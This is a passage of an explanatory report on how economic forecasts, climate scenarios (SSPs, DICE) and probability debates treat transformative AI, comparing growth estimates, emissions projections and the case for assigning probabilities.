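Cunningham found that many economists in effect assume no further progress in AI. This assumption comes from the inputs to their forecasts. Acemoglu's first factor, 20%, comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could help with. The second, 23%, comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, and the IMF and Penn Wharton both reused it in 2025. Researchers for the European Central Bank used GPT-4, released in 2023, to rate 16,937 tasks. These forecasts assume that firms adopt AI gradually over ten years or more, but that the AI itself hardly improves.

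Economists whose models allow AI to improve get very different results. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, for example, modelled full automation within 20 years. The research group Epoch AI built a model called GATE, in which growing investment in computing lets AI take over more tasks. The table shows extra growth in percentage points a year. The figures mix total factor productivity, labour productivity and output, so only the large differences are meaningful.

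| Forecast | Extra growth | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | Savings on labour costs rise from 25% to 40% over decades |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | Cuts costs by 30% on the tasks it helps with |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68–1.3 | At most, matches the effect of electricity in the 1920s |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | Does tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point difficulty scale; no robots |
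| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Total growth of about 18% a year | Does all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE (2025) | Total growth of 30% a year by 2035 | Improves with computing power until it can do most tasks |

The forecasters' disagreement therefore seems to be largely about AI and only partly about economics. Model builders don't always believe their own results. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect 30% growth in the United States within ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that by 2035 the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts is close to a quadrillion dollars, more than the world now produces in a decade.

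Even some forecasts without AGI fall outside the official ranges for decades. Suppose Goldman Sachs is right, and AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for ten years and then nothing. Averaged over 75 years, the boost is only 0.2 points a year, which is less than the 0.3 points in the trustees' optimistic variant. But after ten years productivity would be 16% above the central projection, while the variant would be only 3% above it and would take about 50 years to catch up.

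In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek described a larger boom. In their most optimistic case, AI makes office workers more productive and speeds up innovation, so output nearly doubles in 20 years. At the trustees' optimistic rate, productivity would rise by 47% in that time.

### Why growth might accelerate

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy doubles every 2.6 years. Economists usually think of output as the product of technology, capital and labour. If a country doubles its factories, offices and machines but not its workers, output rises by much less than double, because there are too few workers to make full use of the extra equipment. If it doubles its workers as well, output roughly doubles. People cannot manufacture workers, so growth in rich countries has come to depend mainly on better technology.

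AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000 to build and earns $50,000 a year after running costs, and its owners spend 40% of those earnings on more machine workers. Their number then grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years, even without further inventions.

Now suppose that some of the machines do research and find ways to make each machine worker more productive. Once each one earns $75,000 a year, the same 40% pays for growth of 30% a year. The larger workforce includes more researchers, who find further improvements, so each doubling can take less time than the one before. Replacing researchers as well as other workers can therefore make the growth rate keep rising, rather than raising it only once.

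Davidson thinks something similar has happened before, much more slowly. World output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output could feed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then people in rich countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the loop. Davidson argues this can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years.

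If that is right, the record of steady growth supports the official ranges much less than it appears to, because it comes from a period when more wealth did not produce more workers. AI could restore the link between wealth and labor, since a richer economy can build more machines to do the work.

### What could hold growth back

The main objection is that some tasks will remain hard to automate. Imagine a hospital in which paperwork takes up half of all working hours. If AI did all the paperwork at no cost and the staff spent the time saved on patients, the hospital could treat twice as many. It couldn't treat more than that, however good the AI became at paperwork. In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the work, and every product needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can rise at most to

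1 / (1 − a)

times its former level. With half the work automated, the limit is 2 times. It is 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, and only when AI can do everything does the limit disappear. Where people can substitute one kind of work for another, the limit is higher.

This is a strong argument against 30% growth while people still do a substantial part of the work, but a much weaker defence of the official ranges. By 2100, productivity in the trustees' optimistic variant is about 24% above the central projection. Under the formula, AI could raise productivity by that much by taking over about a fifth of the work, on top of any automation the central projection already allows for. If AI took over 90% of the work in 30 years and output rose to the limit, growth would average 8% a year, which is far below Davidson's threshold but far above any official variant.

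Other obstacles don't depend on AI's abilities. Energy, land and minerals could run short. Governments could restrict AI, and customers may prefer a human teacher or musician even if a machine is as good. Researchers may also need more and more effort to find each new idea. Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed down. AI could make the slowdown worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

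Medicine has one of the clearest bottlenecks, since AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Slow trials are also a reason to trust the UN's population ranges, because new treatments could not reach many people at once. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that trials are a bottleneck but regard this as only the start of the analysis. They ask whether simulation and different rules could make trials faster, and have founded a research organisation to study such bottlenecks. Obstacles that come from law or habit can last for decades, but they would have to last much longer than that to support a 75-year projection.

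### The evidence of 2026

AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics this year. Carollo and colleagues cite its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as an example of AI speeding up research. Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, describes OpenAI's later release of more than 700 mathematical papers on 6 October and the announcement of a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Lin writes that AI now does mathematics better than any person who has ever lived.

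These results contradict the assumption that AI will stay about as capable as it was in 2023. They also support one step in the argument for explosive growth, since AI can now do research at the highest level in at least one field. But mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks, because it requires no laboratory or patients and a computer can check a proof. Lin notes that many scientists in other fields, especially those who do experiments, feel very differently about how close superintelligence is. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

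The economy has changed much less. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what US output would have been without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to US GDP, so the spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the total effect was about 0.6%.

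Both figures measure demand. A similarly expensive boom in building something else could have had much the same effect, so the figures are weak evidence of whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman sees signs that AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate. Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects on productivity so far, and think most of the recent rise in US productivity growth began before generative AI spread, but they expect large and lasting effects later.

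The same statistics also allow a more optimistic reading. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that the economy is entering a "harvest phase" on a J-curve, in which gains follow the slow period of reorganisation that Brynjolfsson expects. That would explain the small effects so far, but a disappointing technology would also show small effects at this stage.

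Investors are expecting something large. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* that US investment in AI infrastructure will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than in the canal, railway, electricity, motorway or telecommunications booms. Wachter and Wachter (2026) write in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending. Their model fits that spending only if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7 times. But people also invested heavily in railways, and the annual growth of rich countries stayed within its usual range.

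AI's small effect on output so far is evidence against forecasts that it would have transformed the economy by now. It is much weaker evidence about 2060, because the argument for explosive growth also implies modest effects until machines can replace most workers. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies.

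Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction people expect AI to take from its expected speed and scale. A ten-year budget projection could remain accurate even if AI eventually replaces most workers and researchers, as long as this happens slowly enough. But in a projection to 2100, such AI could arrive 40 years later than its supporters expect and still push growth outside the official range.

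## Writing transformative AI into scenarios

Scenario builders can include transformative AI without deciding how likely it is. The new climate scenarios already come without probabilities, so a team could add one in which AI has transformed the world. A coastal planner who checks a sea wall against SSP3, a scenario of poor and divided countries, could then also check it against a world that is ten times richer and has robots that can build sea walls.

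This has a practical advantage, because researchers whose estimates for AGI differ by decades will not agree on a probability soon, but they might agree that a scenario is worth examining. Modellers have built several such scenarios since 2024. Most describe a world with more AI in it, but not one that AI has transformed.

### Why the SSPs might need AI

*Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* (Carlsen, Nykvist et al., 2024) argues that AI has probably reached an inflection point and could affect every driver in the SSPs. Most inventions affect only a few. Better batteries change the energy system but have little influence on how many children people have. AI could change growth, education, migration and politics at the same time, and a previously coherent storyline might then stop making sense. SSP4, for example, describes a widening gap between highly educated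 people and everyone else, which is hard to imagine if AI does the educated people's work. The paper concludes that AI could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

Many existing scenarios also resemble each other. In *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, a brief for a UN forum, Carlsen (2024) notes that the great majority of sustainability scenarios fall into six types: business as usual, economic optimism, reformed markets, regional competition, regional sustainability and global sustainable development. Economic optimism comes closest to a world with transformative AI, but people still do the work in those scenarios.

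Carlsen also reports a way to measure how different two scenarios are. Among the SSPs, middle of the road (SSP2) and inequality (SSP4) are closest, at a distance of 2.2, and sustainability and regional rivalry are furthest apart, at 5.6. Carlsen then asked a now very old version of ChatGPT to compare the storylines. In under 15 minutes, it picked out some of the same patterns, such as that SSP2 and SSP4 are close. Carlsen takes this as a sign that AI could help researchers write more varied scenarios, but warns that nobody could trace or repeat the process ChatGPT used. Comparing five existing storylines is also much easier than inventing the one that is missing.

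In *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*, Rylander (2024) reports three directions that Carlsen thinks the field could take. Researchers could stop making long-term social scenarios because the uncertainty is too great. They could keep a database of influences and combine them as each question requires. Or they could let AI help. In practice, most researchers have kept the existing scenarios and added to them.

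### Digital technology inside the SSPs

The SSP storylines hardly mention digital technology. In *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found only one small reference to it, in SSP5, and set out to fill the gap without changing the storylines.

The study uses a UN index of digital government that combines telecommunications, education and online public services. It fitted a statistical model to 62 countries between 2003 and 2020 and found that income per person, research spending and population explained how a country's score developed. It then put each SSP's figures for these three into the model to calculate scores to 2050. SSP5 comes out as the most digital world and SSP3 as the least. Depending on the SSP, 5% to 45% of people in the 62 countries live in places with relatively low scores in 2050. In SSP2, sub-Saharan Africa doesn't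 pass North America's 2020 level until 2085.

These figures are useful for questions such as how much travel remote work might replace in each storyline. They are much less useful for transformative AI, because Fan and colleagues take the SSP income figures as given and calculate digitalization from them, so digital technology cannot raise income in their projections. They acknowledge this, and also point out that a model fitted to the past produces smooth paths, while AI may bring abrupt changes. They write that a breakthrough to AGI could call for a "wholly new scenario architecture".

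Their sequel, written with a partly different team, projects the electricity use of data centres to 2050. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) draws on two past periods. Between 2010 and 2017, data centres did far more work but became so efficient that their electricity use barely changed, and a 1% rise in the digital index went with a 0.5% fall in electricity use. Between 2020 and 2024, demand grew faster than efficiency, and a 1% rise in the index went with a 7.5% rise in electricity use. The paper uses International Energy Agency estimates up to 2030, then bases its lower and upper bounds on the first and second periods respectively.

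In SSP2, data centres' electricity use rises from 270 terawatt-hours in 2020 to about 2,500 in 2050, or almost 5% of the world's electricity. The range for 2050 is 770 to 4,300. The headline range for all five storylines is 1,800 to 5,000, so it excludes the lowest lower bound.

The gap between the efficient and high-consumption data centre futures is wider than the gap between the SSPs in North America and Europe, but narrower in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa. An analyst who runs all five SSPs to cover the uncertainty about AI will therefore miss most of it in the regions that now have most of the data centres. This supports Carlsen and colleagues' complaint, at least for electricity. However, the upper bound only continues the 2020–24 trend, so a faster boom would exceed it.

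### AI and emissions to 2040

In a 2024 *Nature* comment, *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?*, Luers, Koomey and colleagues called for scenarios of AI's effect on the climate. Researchers have since produced some, including those in *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* (2026). For that paper, experts judged which effects of AI were plausible by 2040 and how large they might be. The research team arranged the answers by how fast AI grows, how strict climate policy is and how governments regulate AI, and ran illustrative scenarios through an integrated assessment model.

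The world's total CO2 emissions up to 2040 ranged from 1.4% below to 11% above a baseline without AI. If yearly emissions were otherwise level for 15 years, an 11% increase would add more than a year and a half's worth of emissions, while the best case would save about two and a half months' worth.

The experts consulted for *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* included academics, researchers from non-governmental organisations and people from technology companies, and most took part in every stage. Their range describes what this group found plausible, so the effects of AI could fall outside it. The range is of little use for judging transformative AI unless the group took that possibility seriously.

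Data centres may also be the smaller part of the problem. According to *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets* (2026), digital and AI applications in transport and buildings pose about five times as much risk to energy use and emissions as data centres and other infrastructure. In that study, climate policy has the largest effect on emissions. Digital technology that works in the same direction as climate policy halves the investment the energy system needs, to $35 trillion, and could bring global net zero forward to 2047.

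AI could also affect the climate by speeding up economic growth. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, count this effect alongside the emissions AI causes and prevents. MIT Sloan reports that Sterman and colleagues have built this framework into En-ROADS, a climate policy simulator. The most detailed attempt to trace how faster growth would affect the climate uses an older and simpler model than En-ROADS.

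### AI in the DICE model

DICE, an integrated assessment model developed by the economist William Nordhaus, treats the world as one economy with one planner. Every five years the planner divides output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions to maximize welfare across all generations. Production causes emissions, which cause warming, which destroys part of the output.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add an AI sector to this economy in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. The sector has its own machines and 0.3% of the world's workers. The planner can also invest in AI, and AI output affects the rest of the model in four ways.

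AI speeds up invention. If A is the productivity of the economy, then

growth of A = g + θ × (AI output − AI output already in DICE) × A^(−β).

Here g is the growth that DICE already assumes, and θ sets how strongly AI adds to it. The last factor shrinks as A rises, because new ideas become harder to find. Ye and colleagues include the subtraction to avoid counting AI twice, since the experts behind DICE's growth forecast already had some AI in mind.

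AI also automates work, which raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. That share starts at 30% and can rise to at most 34% in one case and 40% in the other.

The third effect is on emissions. AI equipment emits more carbon per dollar than other equipment does. Ye and colleagues set the AI sector's starting values for 2020 at $0.95 trillion of equipment and 220 million tonnes of CO2 emissions. But AI also helps the whole economy save energy, which can lower total emissions by at most 10%.

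Finally, AI helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings. The share of output lost to warming of T degrees is

0.003467 × T² × [0.58 + 0.42 × (K₀/K)^0.17],

where K is the amount of AI equipment and K₀ its amount in 2020. Without any new AI equipment, the bracket equals 1, and 3°C of warming costs 3.1% of output. With unlimited AI, the bracket falls to 0.58 and the loss to 1.8%.

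Ye and colleagues run two cases. In the first, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computing and communications technology did. They set its direct boost to productivity at 0.265% by 2030, half of Acemoglu's cautious ten-year estimate. In the second, AI sets off a new industrial revolution. There is hardly any direct evidence for this case, so they use past industrial revolutions as a guide. Growth rose by a factor of 2.5 in the first, 2.24 in the second and 2.08 in the third, the digital one. They choose settings that multiply DICE's growth rate in 2100 by about 2.3.

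The table shows both cases under weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year to about $43 in 2100. The social cost of carbon is the damage done by one more tonne of CO2.

| | DICE | Like computing | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2100, before climate damage | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO2) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
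| Warming in 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Social cost of carbon in 2025 | $84 | $61 | $105 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2050 | $166 | $126 | $396 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2100 | $492 | $376 | $4,239 |

AI adds 0.1°C of warming in the computing case and 0.8°C in the industrial revolution case. In the computing case, a larger and more automated economy adds 12.8 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2100 and the AI sector itself adds 9.9 billion, while energy savings cut about 8 billion. In the industrial revolution case, the AI sector alone adds 40.4 billion tonnes a year, roughly what the whole world emits today.

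The social cost of carbon falls in the computing case because AI helps people adapt by more than it adds to the damage. In the industrial revolution case it rises more than eightfold by 2100. Damage is a percentage of output, so each tonne destroys more dollars' worth in a richer world, and each further degree also does more harm than the one before. (In their text, Ye and colleagues quote $425 for 2050 and $4,107 for 2100, but their table lists those figures for runs without adaptation.)

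The welfare-maximising carbon tax for 2025 changes in the other direction. It is $69 in DICE, $53 in the computing case and $36 in the industrial revolution case. This is probably because DICE gives less weight to a dollar of damage when the people who suffer it are richer. With Ye and colleagues' settings, the yearly discount rate is roughly 1.1% plus 1.35 times the growth rate, which gives 3.5% for growth of 1.8% and 6.6% for growth of 4.1%. If growth stayed at those rates, a dollar of damage 75 years from now would count for about 7 cents today in the slower economy and less than 1 cent in the faster one. By 2100, the best tax is higher with an industrial revolution ($557) than without AI ($356).

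Good climate policy would also protect much of AI's benefit. Under weak policy, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's gains in the computing case and a quarter in the other. The best carbon tax reduces that share to less than 4% in either case.

The model is useful for tracing consequences, such as the lower carbon tax today, which few people would have guessed. But the 4.1% growth rate is an input that Ye and colleagues chose by analogy, so it isn't evidence of how fast an economy with transformative AI would grow. It is above the growth rate in every SSP, so even this case would extend the range that climate researchers normally use.

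The emissions look too high. DICE's baseline of 61.8 billion tonnes already exceeds the 55 billion in the High scenario, which climate modellers designed to be as high as plausible. (Ye and colleagues describe their figure as greenhouse gas emissions, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same gases.) The 111 billion tonnes in the industrial revolution case come close to the 126 billion in SSP5-8.5, which the same modellers now consider implausible. Ye and colleagues assume that AI equipment becomes cleaner faster than the rest of the economy only until 2050. They therefore assume that AI capable of doubling the world's growth rate would not speed up the clean-up of its own electricity supply after that date.

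### Three economic scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the next few years but allows for much larger effects. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and some of the paper's starting values come from records of how people use Claude, which is made by the AI company Anthropic. The company has an interest in what people expect of AI, but the direction isn't obvious, because investors are drawn to large effects while mass unemployment would also attract regulators.

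Their model describes the US economy as a large number of tasks. A user chooses how many tasks AI could affect (m), how often people actually use it for them (d) and how much it then lowers the cost (a, as a logarithm). Labour earns 60% of income at the start, so productivity rises by roughly

0.6 × m × d × a.

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Acemoglu's estimate uses the same reasoning, but Korinek and colleagues also solve the full model, because the shortcut becomes inaccurate when the effects are large. In their model, businesses respond by building more machines and data centres, so GDP rises by more than productivity.

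Other settings determine who benefits, including how often AI replaces a worker instead of helping one, how many new tasks for people appear, how easily office workers can change occupations, and how quickly employers in those new occupations hire them. The table shows the main settings and results. "Office workers" means everyone in management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of workers. The GDP and wage figures are differences from an economy without AI.

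| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
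| Office workers' wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of the work that office workers do today. GDP is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn almost exactly the same amount, because their share of GDP is 45% instead of 60%. Owners of capital receive almost all the extra income. Since total wages barely change, such a boom would bring Social Security little additional money.

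Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect. Putting the median answers into the model gives results close to the substantial scenario. The survey is informative about public opinion but is weak evidence about AI, because 40% of the same adults said that AI will never make a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

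The paper acknowledges that it leaves out catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles, financial crises and rapid progress in robotics. The robotics omission is the main reason it stops at 2030. AI speeds up research in the model, but better research doesn't lead to better AI, so new ideas contribute very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. Korinek and colleagues say that the model cannot produce explosive growth driven by research, and that their estimate of the contribution from new ideas is probably too low.

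So the 15.4% comes from AI spreading quickly through office work. Once AI had spread through all office work, growth would presumably slow unless robots or better research kept it going, and the model includes neither.

### Higher numbers or different rules

The most dramatic cases in these two papers are very different. In Ye and colleagues' industrial revolution case, world growth per person reaches 4.1% in 2100, and automation by itself lowers labour's share of income from 70% to about 65% by then. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the US economy grows by 15.4% in 2030, and labour's share falls from 60% to 45% in six years. A reader who saw only Ye and colleagues' paper might think it included a transformative AI scenario.

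A modeller could raise the numbers. But there is a difference between adding a case with higher growth and representing a world in which the model's own rules no longer hold, and in DICE it is possible to see where one turns into the other. In an economy like the one Ye and colleagues describe, output per person grows in the long run by

growth of A / (1 − capital's share of income).

A richer economy builds more machines, which make it richer still, and this effect is stronger when capital's share of income is higher. Suppose productivity, A, grows by 1% a year. With a capital share of 30%, output per person grows by 1.4% a year. With 40%, the highest value Ye and colleagues allow, it grows by 1.7%, and with 90% it would grow by 10%. At 100%, the formula divides by zero. The argument for explosive growth rests on this last case, which the 40% ceiling excludes before the model runs.

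Faster growth would also make other equations give absurd results. If the world's stock of machines grew by 15% a year for 50 years, it would become about 1,100 times as large. Emissions in the model depend on the number of machines, so even if each machine became 2% cleaner every year, the world would emit almost 400 times as much as it does now. No one could find that much coal and oil to burn. The equation is a reasonable summary of economies that have grown by a few percent a year, but it isn't useful for one growing this fast.

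The scenarios by Ye and colleagues similarly exclude technologies that would end the problem. They assume that AI, however good it becomes, can lower emissions by at most 10% through energy savings and prevent at most 42% of climate damage. These limits were chosen carefully, but one of the two main estimates behind the 10% limit, from the International Energy Agency, leaves out breakthroughs that AI might bring about. AI that made it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air could turn the highest-emission scenario into the lowest. A modeller can add such a technology by hand and still have a good scenario, but its results would depend almost entirely on which invention the modeller chose.

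New political orders are harder to write into scenarios. DICE has one planner and one typical household, so it cannot represent a government that loses its tax base or a company that owns most of the world's labour force. The SSPs do better because they begin as stories, and one of them, regional rivalry, is already political. A new one could describe a world in which a few owners of AI hold most of the power. But modellers would then have to turn it into projections of population and income for each country up to 2100, using relationships from a time when states needed their citizens to work and pay taxes.

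Loss of human control conflicts with the most basic assumption in DICE, that somebody steers the world economy for people's benefit. The model works by finding the choices that achieve this. If humans no longer made those choices, the model would have nothing to solve for, and nobody could impose the carbon tax it recommends. A scenario team could still describe such a world in words, as government foresight units can, or end the projection at the point where control is lost. Either would be more honest than a smooth line to 2100, but neither would produce a figure that a pension actuary could use.

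Scenarios are still useful despite this limit. A high-growth case is easy to add and would let planners test things that present scenarios don't, such as how a pension system would fare if GDP rose and wages didn't. For a break in the rules, Carlsen's idea of a database may be more suitable than a sixth SSP. Planners could combine "machines replace most workers" with "carbon removal is cheap" or "borders close" to suit their own problem, without having to accept one complete story about the rest of the century.

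Leaving out the probability also causes problems. Readers might mistake an AI scenario for a forecast, as they did with SSP5-8.5. Given three columns labelled modest, substantial and extreme, they may settle on the middle one. Some decisions also need a single answer. In Ye and colleagues' model, the right carbon tax for 2025 is $69, $53 or $36, depending on which future is coming. A government can learn from this that AI matters for climate policy today, but not which tax to set.

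## The view that it should be given a probability

Supporters of this view want institutions to state a probability for transformative AI and carry it through their projections. For example, a government has to choose a carbon tax before it knows how strongly AI will affect growth. If each of Ye and colleagues' cases had a probability, their model could be used to calculate the single tax that does best on average.

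### Why experts should supply the number

A decision about the distant future usually implies a probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose a city can build a sea wall now for $100 million or wait 20 years. Waiting would bring an expected $40 million of flood damage, but if AI has transformed construction by then, the wall will cost only $10 million. If p is the probability of that, waiting costs on average, ignoring interest,

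40 + 10p + 100(1 − p) = 140 − 90p

million dollars. This is less than $100 million only if p is above 44%. A council that builds now to save money is therefore acting as if p were below 44%, even if nobody at the meeting mentioned AI.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made the best-known argument for stating the probability openly. In *Climate Change*, Schneider (2006) argued that politicians who weigh global warming against housing, security and clean water need to know both its probability and its consequences, because risk is the product of the two. If scientists refuse to estimate the odds, politicians will have to guess "what they think the experts think". Schneider accepted that the experts' estimates would be subjective and might deserve little confidence. But according to the IPCC (2007), supporters of expert probabilities add that researchers have techniques for controlling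 well-known biases in such judgements, which decision-makers would not use if they made the estimates themselves.

Some of Schneider's colleagues replied that the future of society is unknowable. Schneider asked why, in that case, they were not all working to stop the next 10-kilometre asteroid. They weren't because they knew the odds were about one in 100 million a year. The example illustrates well why odds are useful, but it is weaker evidence that experts can estimate them for society, because asteroids of that size have hit the Earth several times in 600 million years, while AI has never transformed an economy.

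### The dispute over the 2000 emissions scenarios

Schneider was criticising the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which used six computer models to produce 40 scenarios without climate policy, arranged around four storylines. One storyline, A1, described a rich, globalised world, and its most polluting version, A1FI, relied on fossil fuels. Another, B1, described a cleaner and more equal world. The report called all the scenarios "equally sound" and gave none a probability.

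Schneider thought it ridiculous to treat A1FI and B1 as equally likely, and used to ask audiences which was more probable. Out of thousands of people, no more than half a dozen chose B1.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied for the scenario team that researchers should study all possible outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, set out the arguments on both sides. The scenario team held that social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones, and that subjective probabilities hide ignorance behind expert opinion. A computer that draws population, income and technology independently may also combine values that are inconsistent with each other. Schneider's side answered that scientists often have to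 estimate probabilities for natural systems they can't measure either.

Later events offer some support to both sides. A1FI resembles SSP5-8.5, which climate modellers now consider implausible. The world has not followed B1 either, but Schneider's audiences may well have confidently chosen the worse of the two forecasts. But the team's refusal to assign probabilities did not keep them out of the science. The climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper wanted to calculate the probability of different amounts of warming, so they gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight. Each storyline's weight then depended on how many scenarios modellers had happened to produce for it. Schneider had warned about this, and it happened within a year or so.

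Assigning a probability is also difficult because people react to forecasts. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider these reactions largely unpredictable, and Patt and Dessai (2005), in *Communicating uncertainty*, conclude that nobody can meaningfully quantify uncertainty about human choices. If a government announced a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2045, voters might demand a ban or investors might double their spending, either of which would change the probability.

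Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, add that decision-makers tend to treat any published distribution as the true likelihood of events, and to trust the experts whose numbers suit their priorities. A minister who wants to spend more might cite the forecaster who gives the highest probability. But a minister given only scenarios could likewise cite the most convenient one.

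The 2008 paper, led by Detlef van Vuuren, who later led the ScenarioMIP paper, offers a compromise. It gives the storylines no probabilities, but estimates probabilities within each one. Economic growth, for example, is easier to predict if we assume a world committed to globalisation. The team chose ranges for the inputs to suit each storyline, then drew values from them for 750 runs of an energy model. Without climate policy, emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. The same method would work for AI. Economists could estimate the range of growth with transformative AI and the range without it, and readers could supply their own probability of the event.

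The dispute over assigning probabilities to climate scenarios continues. ScenarioMIP still declines to do so, and *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020) defends leaving them out. But EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) explains how to assign them.

### Probabilistic projections since then

Several groups assigned probabilities to emissions scenarios without the IPCC. Webster and colleagues (2002) produced scenarios for the next 100 years with known probabilities. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, argues that scenarios without relative likelihoods are of limited use for assessing whether the world will meet the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement.

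The most influential projections of this kind are in *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), which gives probability distributions for population, income and emissions up to 2300. The team used them in a 2022 *Nature* paper, *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2*, to estimate that each tonne of CO2 does $185 of damage, more than three times the US government's figure at the time.

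Their income projections start with the model by Müller, Stock and Watson, which uses the record since 1900 to simulate many possible growth paths. Some paths become absurd over three centuries, so Rennert and colleagues censored the most extreme values. They then asked ten experts on economic growth for their own ranges, and weighted each expert according to how well they answered questions with known answers. Finally, they adjusted the probabilities of the simulated paths until the whole set matched the experts' combined judgement.

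This method gives a sudden break in growth no branch or probability of its own. An expert who expected AI to transform the economy could raise the top of their range, and the team could then give more weight to the fastest paths. But reweighting can't create a path the original model never produced. Censoring is a sensible way to remove absurd results, but it might also remove paths like the one the economy would follow if AI transformed it.

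Welch (2024), in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, relies even more on the past. Welch complains that without probabilities, a one-in-a-billion scenario can claim as much attention as one with a 50% chance. The paper proposes replacing the SSPs with projections of three quantities, based mainly on past trends:

emissions = population × income per person × emissions per dollar of income.

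If population grows roughly as the United Nations expects, and income and technical progress keep to their historical pace, people emit about 4,200 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2100. Welch's high case, 6,300 billion tonnes, puts population and income at their 99th percentile and assumes extremely slow technical progress. The percentiles come from one or two centuries of data without transformative AI, so a projection can be fully probabilistic and still give transformative AI almost no chance.

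### Putting the event into the arithmetic

An institution that wants to include the event explicitly can treat the future as a mixture of two cases. Let T stand for transformative AI, p for its probability and Y for income at the end of the projection. The expected value, or mean, is

E[Y] = p · E[Y | T] + (1 − p) · E[Y | not T].

The vertical bar means "given". The rule takes the average income in each case and weights it by the probability of that case.

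Take a projection over 50 years. Government agencies' long-run forecasts of US growth are typically around 1.7% a year, which would multiply income by 2.3. Growth of 4.1%, as in Ye and colleagues' industrial revolution case, would multiply it by 7.5. With p = 0.3,

E[Y] = 0.3 × 7.5 + 0.7 × 2.3 ≈ 3.9.

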